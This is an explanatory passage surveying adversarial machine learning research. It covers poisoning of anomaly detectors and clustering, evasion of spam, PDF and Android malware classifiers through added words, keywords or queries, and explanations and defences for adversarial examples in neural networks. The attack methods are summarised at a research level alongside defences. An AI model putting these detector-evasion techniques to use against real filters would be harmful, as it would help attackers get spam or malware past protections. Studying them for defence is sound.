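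*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies an attacker who wants to get a particular exploit past such a detector. The attacker can send new examples but can't change old ones, and always knows where the centre is. The average has a breakdown point of zero, but the detector limits the effect of each poisoned point by rejecting anything further than the radius r from the centre. The attacker's best choice is a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. With n examples already in memory, this moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The accepted region moves with the centre, so the next poisoned point can lie a little further out.

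If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. After k poisoned points, the centre has moved by

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ r ln(1 + k/n).

If a detector has n examples, an attacker needs about 1.7n points to move the centre by one radius and about 147n to move it by five, which is 147,000 points for a detector with 1,000 examples. But Huang and colleagues point out that a detector that never discards data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

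Most detectors therefore hold a fixed number of examples and drop one whenever they add one. If the detector drops an example at random, each poisoned point moves the centre by r/n on average, so k points move it by rk/n. A shift of five radii then takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000. Dropping the oldest example is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored example most similar to the new one, which preserves more of the original variety. In simulations with 100 stored examples, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and grew faster when the data had more features. With 100 features, the attack was about as fast as against random removal.

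Real exploits may need much smaller shifts than this. Kloft and Laskov collected 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and generated exploits of 20 kinds. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The exploits typically lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 0.18n points if the detector replaces old data and 0.20n if it keeps everything, so keeping all the data would hardly have helped. When they attacked a detector that held 250 examples and replaced the one most similar to each new arrival, they never had to send more than 35% of 250 points.

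These calculations assume that the attacker can send poisoned points one after another. On a busy server, normal requests arrive in between and pull the centre back. Suppose a share ν of the incoming examples are poisoned and the centre has already moved a distance D. On average, each new example then pushes the centre forward by νr/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = r × ν/(1 − ν),

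and the average shift never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 20% of the traffic can move the centre by a quarter of a radius, while a shift of five radii would take over 83% of the traffic. For the 20 kinds of exploit, the formula gives minimum shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. In a simulation of the exploit with the 15.2% threshold, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

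The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every normal example. As the centre moves, some normal examples fall outside the radius, where they stop pulling it back and cause false alarms, which warn the operator. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector stop updating and return to a safe earlier state if its false alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, they prove that an attacker with 15% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.182 radii on average, compared with 0.176 in the simpler formula. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, which might mean holding back a day's data before training on it.

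### Making a flood look like normal variation

Other detectors learn how normal data vary as well as where their centre is. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed one for the large backbone networks that connect cities, to find denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A flow is the traffic from one entry point to one exit point, and it may cross several links. The detector uses only the total traffic on each link, where a flood along one flow can be hard to notice.

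A few very large flows account for most of the traffic, so the totals on different links tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these shared patterns. It subtracts each link's average, then finds the direction, or combination of links, along which the measurements have the greatest variance (average squared distance from the mean). Each later direction is the one with the greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The detector treats the first few directions as normal. It removes the part of each new measurement that lies along them and raises an alarm if the rest, called the residual, is too large.

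A PCA detector treats the directions in which traffic varies most as normal, whatever causes the variation. If a flow varies enough, its direction becomes one of these, and the detector stops reacting to changes along it. This can happen without an attacker. In the network Nelson studied, the detector was already very vulnerable to floods on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed in *Antidote* that attackers can create such blind spots by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow they plan to flood.

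For example, suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 100 on A and 4 on B. The detector treats only the direction of greatest variance as normal. That direction is A, so the residual is the deviation on B. A flood that adds 30 units to B is 15 times B's standard deviation and triggers an alarm. The table shows what happens if the attacker sent chaff over B during training.

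| Chaff on link B | Average added traffic | Variance on B | Main direction | Flood of 30 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | A | caught |
| 15 units all the time | 15 | 4 | A | caught |
| 30 units half of the time, at random | 15 | 229 | B | missed |
| 50 units a tenth of the time, at random | 5 | 229 | B | missed |

Steady chaff doesn't help the attacker because it adds no variance. Irregular chaff makes B the main direction, so the residual becomes the deviation on A, which the flood doesn't affect. Variance depends on squared distances, so rare large bursts can have the same effect as frequent smaller ones while using a third of the traffic. In a real network, where flows share links, the normal directions gradually turn towards the attacker's flow.

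### How much chaff it takes

The researchers used six months of traffic records from 2004 from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes and 144 flows. They trained the detector on one week of five-minute measurements and simulated floods on every flow in the following week. They chose two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector worked especially well.

The study compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker watches the link where the flow enters the network and adds chaff only when that link is busier than usual, adding more the busier it is. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but this case indicates how much damage chaff might do.

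Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods by the locally informed attacker and 38% by the globally informed one. With about 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker got past it more than 90% of the time. The uninformed attacker had the least success. Changing the alarm threshold wouldn't help, because with 20% chaff from a locally informed attacker, the detector performed close to random guessing at every threshold.

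Even the strategy calculated for the globally informed attacker added chaff only along the flow the attacker planned to flood. Controlling the rest of the network would therefore help little, and most of that attacker's advantage comes from knowing the traffic.

### Poisoning a little more each week

Each time operators retrain the detector, as they do regularly, they can first discard any measurements that the current version flags. In the two-link example, the clean detector would flag the first burst of 30 units, so it would never enter the training data. An attacker can get around this by starting with bursts too small to flag. The next version of the detector then accepts slightly larger ones, much as each poisoned point moves the edge of a centroid detector's accepted region. The researchers call this the boiling frog attack.

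They tested it on simulated traffic modelled on Abilene's, because the real traffic changed so much over the months that PCA often performed poorly even without poisoning. The attacker was locally informed, and the detector retrained every week on the data it had not flagged. After three weeks, the detector missed more than 70% of all floods when chaff increased the average traffic on the attacked links by 15% a week, and half when the increase was 5% a week. With 2% weekly growth it missed more than half after ten weeks, and 1% growth took longer still.

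At the three slower rates, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff. At the 15% rate it discarded much more at first, but a month of poisoning left it no better at spotting chaff than at the slower rates.

In the earlier experiment, an attacker who did all the poisoning in one week had to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, so the slow attack saves little traffic. Its main advantage is that the filter lets most of the chaff through.

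### Measuring spread with medians

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, ANTIDOTE. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. This is the median distance of the measurements from their median, and like the median, it has a breakdown point of one half. ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search to find the directions with the greatest spread, because no efficient exact method is known. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

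In the two-link example, bursts of 50 units a tenth of the time raise the variance on B from 4 to 229, but they raise its median absolute deviation only from about 1.3 to 1.5. The median absolute deviation on A is 6.7, so the main direction stays close to A and ANTIDOTE still detects the flood. Chaff of 30 units half of the time does evade detection. The median on B then falls between the two groups of measurements, and nearly all of them lie about 15 units from it, so B's median absolute deviation rises above A's.

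The Abilene results were similar. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE did almost as well as PCA. With locally informed chaff, it missed about half as many floods as PCA. The globally informed attacker, whose chaff was calculated to defeat PCA, had the least success. Random chaff, which shifted about half the measurements, remained as effective as before.

ANTIDOTE also resisted the slow attack better. With growth of 1% or 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed floods rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE discarded more of the chaff as it grew. But none of these attackers designed their chaff to defeat ANTIDOTE, and Nelson leaves open what the worst possible attack on it would be.

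### Joining clusters with a few points

Clustering algorithms differ in which points most affect the result, and this determines how an attacker can mislead them. Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members. Clusters farther apart than a cutoff chosen by the user stay separate.

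Single-linkage clustering measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest members alone, so an attacker can merge clusters by adding a few points between them. Suppose 100 points are spread evenly between 0 and 6 on a line, another 100 lie between 10 and 16, and clusters merge if they are closer than a cutoff of 1.5. The gap of 4 keeps the two groups apart. If an attacker adds points at 7.33 and 8.67, no gap is wider than 1.34, and everything merges into one cluster. Two points would be enough even if each group had a million members. Dutrisac and Skillicorn proposed this kind of attack, known as bridging.

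The popular k-means algorithm is much less vulnerable to bridging. It divides the data into a chosen number of clusters, k, to minimise the sum of squared distances between each point and its cluster's average. In the example, with k = 2, each bridging point joins the nearer group and moves its average by about 0.04. But distant points can distort the clusters. A single false point at 100 would add about 7,500 to the sum if it joined the nearer group, whereas merging the two real groups adds 5,000. The best solution therefore gives the false point its own cluster and puts all 200 real points in the other. Single linkage with a fixed cutoff would also leave the false point by itself, but would keep the real groups separate.

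K-means may settle on a worse solution depending on where it starts. According to *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013), this makes it almost impossible to predict reliably how its clusters will change when the data change.

Biggio and colleagues tested bridging attacks on single-linkage clustering, assuming the attacker knew the data and the algorithm. The attacker considers one point in each gap between neighbouring clusters, adds the one expected to change the clustering most, and repeats. The datasets were artificial points, malicious programs described by their web traffic, and handwritten digits. The table gives average results for one version of the attack.

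| Data | Poison (% of total) | Most pieces from one original cluster | Most original clusters mixed in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 20 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Malicious programs | 5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 33.9 | 1.0 |

On the programs and digits, bridging mostly split clusters instead of merging them, while adding the same number of points at random positions did neither. Bridging probably caused splits because, after each added point, the researchers chose the cutoff that kept the clusters as close as possible to the original ones. Keeping bridged clusters apart requires a lower cutoff, which also breaks up sparse clusters. With a fixed cutoff, as in the example, the bridged clusters would merge. The researchers' method favours the defender, since a real system wouldn't know the original clusters.

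The number of pieces can exaggerate the damage, because a single point that breaks away counts as a piece. A digit cluster split into 34 pieces might be one large group and 33 isolated points.

An attacker may instead want to hide a malicious program in an existing cluster without disturbing the other clusters. Biggio and colleagues describe changing the program's features to move it closer to the nearest member of that cluster, while limiting the changes so that the program should still work. Single linkage makes this easier because the program has to resemble only one member. In the example, a point at 17.4 would join the group that ends at 16, even though it is further from the group's average than any original member.

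## Why can small changes to an input defeat a trained linear classifier?

An attacker who can't poison the training data can still try evasion, for example by rewording an advertisement until it gets past a spam filter. Linear classifiers are easy to evade because their scores are sums. Many changes, each harmless alone, can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it the same way.

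### How small changes add up

A linear classifier predicts from the sign of w·x + b. If an attacker changes the features by d₁, d₂ and so on, the score changes by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may change each feature by at most e. The best choice is to lower every feature with a positive weight by e and raise every feature with a negative weight by e. Each feature then lowers the score by e times the size of its weight, which is the most it can do, and the whole score falls by

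e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, their absolute values add up to 39.2. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most e = 0.1 can then shift the score by 3.92. An SVM's margin covers scores from −1 to 1, so this shift can move an image from beyond one side of the margin to beyond the other. An image that scores 2 reaches the decision boundary with changes of about 0.05 per pixel.

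Random noise of the same size shifts the classifier's score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and each of 784 pixels rises or falls by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The deliberate change shifts the score 28 times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of features. A classifier that is accurate on noisy images can therefore still misclassify images altered by an attacker.

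The formula gives the largest shift an attacker could cause. Images of real digits are mostly black background, and a black pixel can't get any darker, so some of the changes are impossible. The shift also matters only relative to the scores, since doubling all the weights doubles both.

### Cancelling guilty words with innocent ones

A spammer can't change a word by a tenth, since a word is either in the message or not. But because the classifier adds up its features, enough words typical of legitimate mail will outweigh any word typical of spam. Naive Bayes filters share this weakness because taking logarithms turns their product of ratios into a sum, which makes them linear classifiers too. In the earlier example, a spammer who needs the word "free" can cancel its effect by adding "meeting". The spammer can also hide a word typical of spam by misspelling it, as in Biggio and colleagues'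 example of "che4p" for "cheap".

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats the contest between a spammer and a spam filter as a game. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and each spam message that gets through earns something. The spammer looks for the least expensive set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the message would earn.

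One test used messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message it receives, the filter finds the spam messages that a spammer would have altered to produce it and adds up their probabilities. It missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. It wrongly blocked no more than one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. One reason is that a spammer would rarely send an obvious advertisement unaltered, so a message that looks like one is more likely to be legitimate.

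The result depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the original filter completely but doesn't realise that the new one accounts for the attack. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, they never settled into a stable pattern over added words. Once spammers used a word heavily, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped it, and the filter then started treating it as one again.

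### Learning the weights by asking

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights, but they may be able to send test messages to an account that it protects and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such queries an attacker needs to find a cheap evasion. For features that can take any value, their method works as follows:

1. Take one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. Change the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
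2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input lies almost on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. Find out how far each other feature has to move, on its own, to bring the input back across the boundary.

The attacker can work out the relative weights from these distances. If one feature has to move by 1 and another by 4, the first has four times the weight of the second. The attacker then changes only the feature that shifts the score most for the sacrifice it requires. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close as the attacker likes to the evasion requiring the least sacrifice, and that the number of queries grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of features.

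Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder to investigate. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to know all the weights. Lowd and Meek's attack starts with a legitimate message and gradually brings it closer to the spam the attacker wants to send. Each step undoes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If every change to the spam is equally undesirable to the attacker, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass the filter, at least one of its changes would help more than some pair of the current changes combined, so another replacement would still be possible.

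They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other logistic regression. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 words, the median disguise changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. Finding it took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed about a tenth as many queries and slightly more changes. No disguise used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures leave out 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression, in which the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from.

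*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result from linear classifiers to any classifier for which one of the two classes occupies a convex region, such as the ball of normal data around the centre of a centroid detector. Its method finds evasions that change the input by close to the minimum needed, without reconstructing the boundary.

### A reusable list of good words

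A spammer with millions of messages to send wants one list of words that works for all of them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared ways to build such a list. When the attacker couldn't query the filter, picking words that are common in public texts but rare in spam worked best. An attacker who can query the filter finds a message that it only just blocks, adds dictionary words to the message one at a time, and keeps the words that get it through. A slower version also finds the strongest of these words by testing them against words that the filter associates with spam.

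The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Way of choosing words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures for public texts are a best case for the attacker, because they come from whichever of four sources worked best against each filter. News articles worked best against naive Bayes but worst against logistic regression, where the attacker needed 735 words. Words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been using random words.

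Without an attacker, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier for an attacker to evade by querying the filter because it relied on a few very large weights. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the score change a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights forced the attacker to add 60–100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

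The only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Adding the strongest word list to spam made naive Bayes block 87% less of it and logistic regression over 99% less. After retraining on messages that contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. A filter can therefore recover from a known list, but a spammer who finds new words faster than the operator retrains the filter would still get spam through.

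The word counts apply to filters trained on mail from 2004, with thresholds strict enough to block 10% of legitimate messages. In a brief test, filters limited to blocking 5% were easier to evade.

### One direction for every input

For a linear classifier, the quickest way to lower the score is the same for every input, because the gradient of w·x + b is w. An attacker who has found the best changes for one malicious file can make the same changes to another, as far as that file's contents allow.

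A curved boundary has no such universal direction, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient along the way. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into a general attack. It starts from a malicious input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, pulls the result back if it breaks a rule about permitted changes, and repeats. For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

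−2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ),

so the direction depends on which support vectors are nearby.

They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, each trained on 500 files. As in the poisoning attack on LASSO, the features were keyword counts, about 100 of them. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one can break a file, while the PDF format makes it easy to append content. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

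Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM, whatever the value of C. In most cases, the attack added one keyword, "/Linearized", repeatedly because it had the largest weight in the attacker's favour. Each count was capped at 100, which was far too high to stop this. If the detector had recorded only whether each keyword was present, the attacker would have needed several different ones.

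Without inside knowledge of the detector, the attacker queried it to label 100 other files and trained a substitute model on them. Evasions designed using the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than those designed with inside knowledge.

SVMs with a Gaussian kernel resisted the attack better than linear ones. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either, because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary and gave the attack almost no gradient to follow. The network's output g lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). For a file that scores 0.999, this factor is about 0.001. When the researchers also rewarded the attack for moving towards known harmless files, it got past the networks far more often, which showed that they were still vulnerable despite the flat scores.

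An input can cross a classifier's decision boundary well before it resembles the other class. In a test on MNIST digits, an attack made a linear SVM label a 3 as a 7, even though the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

### What a penalty on the weights protects against

Designers penalise large weights, a technique called regularisation, to help a model work on new data. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that for SVMs this penalty is also an exact defence against a certain opponent.

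Their opponent may move the training points before the SVM learns from them, as long as the distances add up to no more than c. Moving a point by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖. It raises the loss by exactly this much if the point already has a positive loss and the opponent moves it in the worst direction. If the two classes overlap, every straight boundary leaves at least one such point, so the opponent can do the most damage by spending the whole budget on it. The worst possible total is therefore

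(sum of the hinge losses) + c‖w‖.

Training an SVM for the worst case means minimising the ordinary sum of losses plus a penalty on the weights. The usual SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead, but this gives the same solutions for a suitable C.

The budget c is shared across the entire training set, but an attacker evading a detector can alter every malicious input. If each of 1,000 training points could move by c, the penalty might have to be as large as 1,000c‖w‖. An SVM with a penalty chosen for accuracy may therefore have little protection against evasion, which fits the PDF detector's failure at every value of C. The equivalence also holds only when the classes overlap. A Gaussian kernel can separate any training set in which identical points have the same label, and in that case the penalty is only an upper limit on the extra loss.

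The right penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker can change every feature a little, as in the 784-pixel example, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so the designer should penalise that sum. If the attacker has a fixed total amount of change, the best attack puts it all on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the designer should penalise that weight.

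Two classifiers with 100 features illustrate the difference. One has 100 weights of size 0.1, while the other has four weights of size 0.5 and the rest zero. Both have ‖w‖ = 1, so the usual SVM penalty is the same for both. The table shows how far an attacker can shift each score.

| What the attacker may change | Even weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature, by up to 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
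| Any features, if the whole change has length 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two features, by up to 1 each | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Concentrating the weights protects against an attacker who can adjust every pixel slightly, while spreading them protects against one who can change only a few words. Experiments support both claims. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) defends a linear classifier of MNIST digits against small changes to every pixel by first reducing each image to a sparse description, one made up mostly of zeros. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) reports that SVMs with a penalty on the largest weight were far more secure than ordinary SVMs when the attacker changed few features. For attacks that change many features, it describes the ordinary SVM as a good compromise.

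### Spreading the weight

Even weights suit malware detection because each change to a malicious program risks breaking it. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested even weights on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear SVM. Its features record whether an app contains certain items, such as a permission to send text messages or a particular web address. An attacker can add many of these harmlessly, for instance by putting a web address in code that never runs. Removing one is harder and may stop the app from working.

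The researchers trained the detectors on 30,000 apps at a time, using 10,000 features, and set them to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. They simulated an attacker who knows all the weights and changes the most useful features first. Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes.

Sec-SVM, an alternative to Drebin, trains in the same way but keeps every weight within fixed limits. Its largest weight was about 0.5, compared with roughly 2.5 for Drebin, so changing one feature could lower its score by at most about 0.5. The attacker had to change 15 features to reduce Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%. Averaging the weights of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the data and features, also spread the weight across features, but it did so less evenly and gave less protection than Sec-SVM.

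Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than Drebin, but it has to check many more features because few of its weights are zero. LASSO sets many weights to zero, which leaves an attacker fewer features to overcome.

Spreading a classifier's weights more evenly across features forces an attacker to make more changes, but it can't make up for features that are easy to fake. After enough changes, the simulated malware had almost the same features as harmless apps. Demontis and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm could then reliably tell the two apart, and that the designer would need features that are harder to manipulate.

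## Why are neural networks sensitive to tiny input changes?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums, as a linear classifier does, and then applies a nonlinear function to each, often by replacing negative values with zero. With enough of these units, a network can represent almost any boundary between classes. It could therefore keep the same label when any training image is changed slightly, which a linear classifier can't do, but ordinary training doesn't produce such networks.

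In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They got AlexNet, an image classifier, to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Much larger random noise, of size 1, made the digits barely readable to people, yet about half still received the right label.

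Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets of image space, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near every image. This doesn't explain why training would create such pockets, and researchers have since proposed several other causes.

### Too linear

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A unit that replaces negative values with zero is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is linear over sizeable regions. Designers like such units because they make training easier. But if a network is nearly linear around an image, many small changes can add up as they do in a linear classifier, with the gradient of the loss taking the place of the weights. This suggests an attack that needs only one step:

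altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image).

Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The table shows the results on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25.

| Model | Error on altered digits (%) | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Neural network | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| RBF network | 55.4 | 1.2 |

An RBF network responds only to inputs near learned centres, much like an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, so it is far from linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one, it still made many mistakes, though with almost no confidence. They also tried deeper RBF networks, but those that resisted the attack fitted even their training data poorly.

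A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. The same attack works on photographs with much smaller changes.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised three objections. The first is that adding pixels increases the attack's effect and the ordinary score in the same proportion. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear SVM were as visible as before.

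Second, some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could cross the boundary only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice. Third, the changes that fool a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool deep networks look like faint noise.

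Attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, also work better than the one-step attack. If networks were linear around each image, the extra steps would not help.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can separate the classes well and still run very close to the data. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a second always lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and says nothing about the animal. A classifier that uses only the first feature makes no mistakes, and an attacker must change that feature by 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier with the score

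first feature + 50 × second feature

makes no mistakes either, because the second term never exceeds 0.5. But an attacker can take a typical cat to the boundary by lowering the second feature by 0.02. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, where the training loss does little to hold it in place.

One experiment used SVMs trained to tell 3s from 7s, with C between 0.00001 and 10. As C rose, the angle between the SVM's weights and the line joining the two class averages grew from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. Above that, the SVM overfitted, its weights shifted towards low-variance directions, and smaller changes were enough to fool it. The changes also began to resemble the faint noise that fools deep networks.

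Tanay and Griffin therefore suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting. But penalizing large weights prevented the tilt only when the SVM worked directly on pixel values, which a deep network's later layers don't do. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since each network should overfit in its own way.

### Errors in high-dimensional space

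Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether many dimensions are enough to put an error near every input. They trained models to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points, while two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.4 apart.

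On a sphere with many dimensions, almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. With 500 dimensions and a radius of 1, a point's typical height above or below the equator is 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose any kind of model misclassifies 1% of the points on this sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points if they form a single cap around a pole. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of about 0.10, so an average point is at most about 0.10 from the nearest error. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

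The proof assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, but images aren't. Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the digits' geometry doesn't force errors to be that close. The limit also doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the two spheres almost perfectly even under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that this kind of geometry alone probably can't explain adversarial examples in real images.

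### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are using real patterns that people can't see, whereas the explanations so far treat adversarial examples as a sign that the network has misunderstood the data. For instance, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Training would teach the network to use the texture because it helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing.

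They tested this with training images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it a cat.
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

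The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to label dogs as cats and would misclassify the ordinary test images. Much of the new network's accuracy must therefore have come from the small alterations, so they contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures.

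In response, Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns, as shown by how little a network trained on them learns about normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features needn't be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones, since networks should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

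In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) sorted adversarial examples into two kinds by testing each one on four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. An alteration that also affects these networks probably uses a feature of the data, while one that affects only the original network exploits a quirk of that network, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. Random cropping, flipping, slight rotation and recolouring restored the correct label of bug-based examples about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time.

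### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid fragile features. Adversarial training supplies one by replacing the loss on each training image with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

average over the training set of (largest loss at x + δ, for any permitted change δ).

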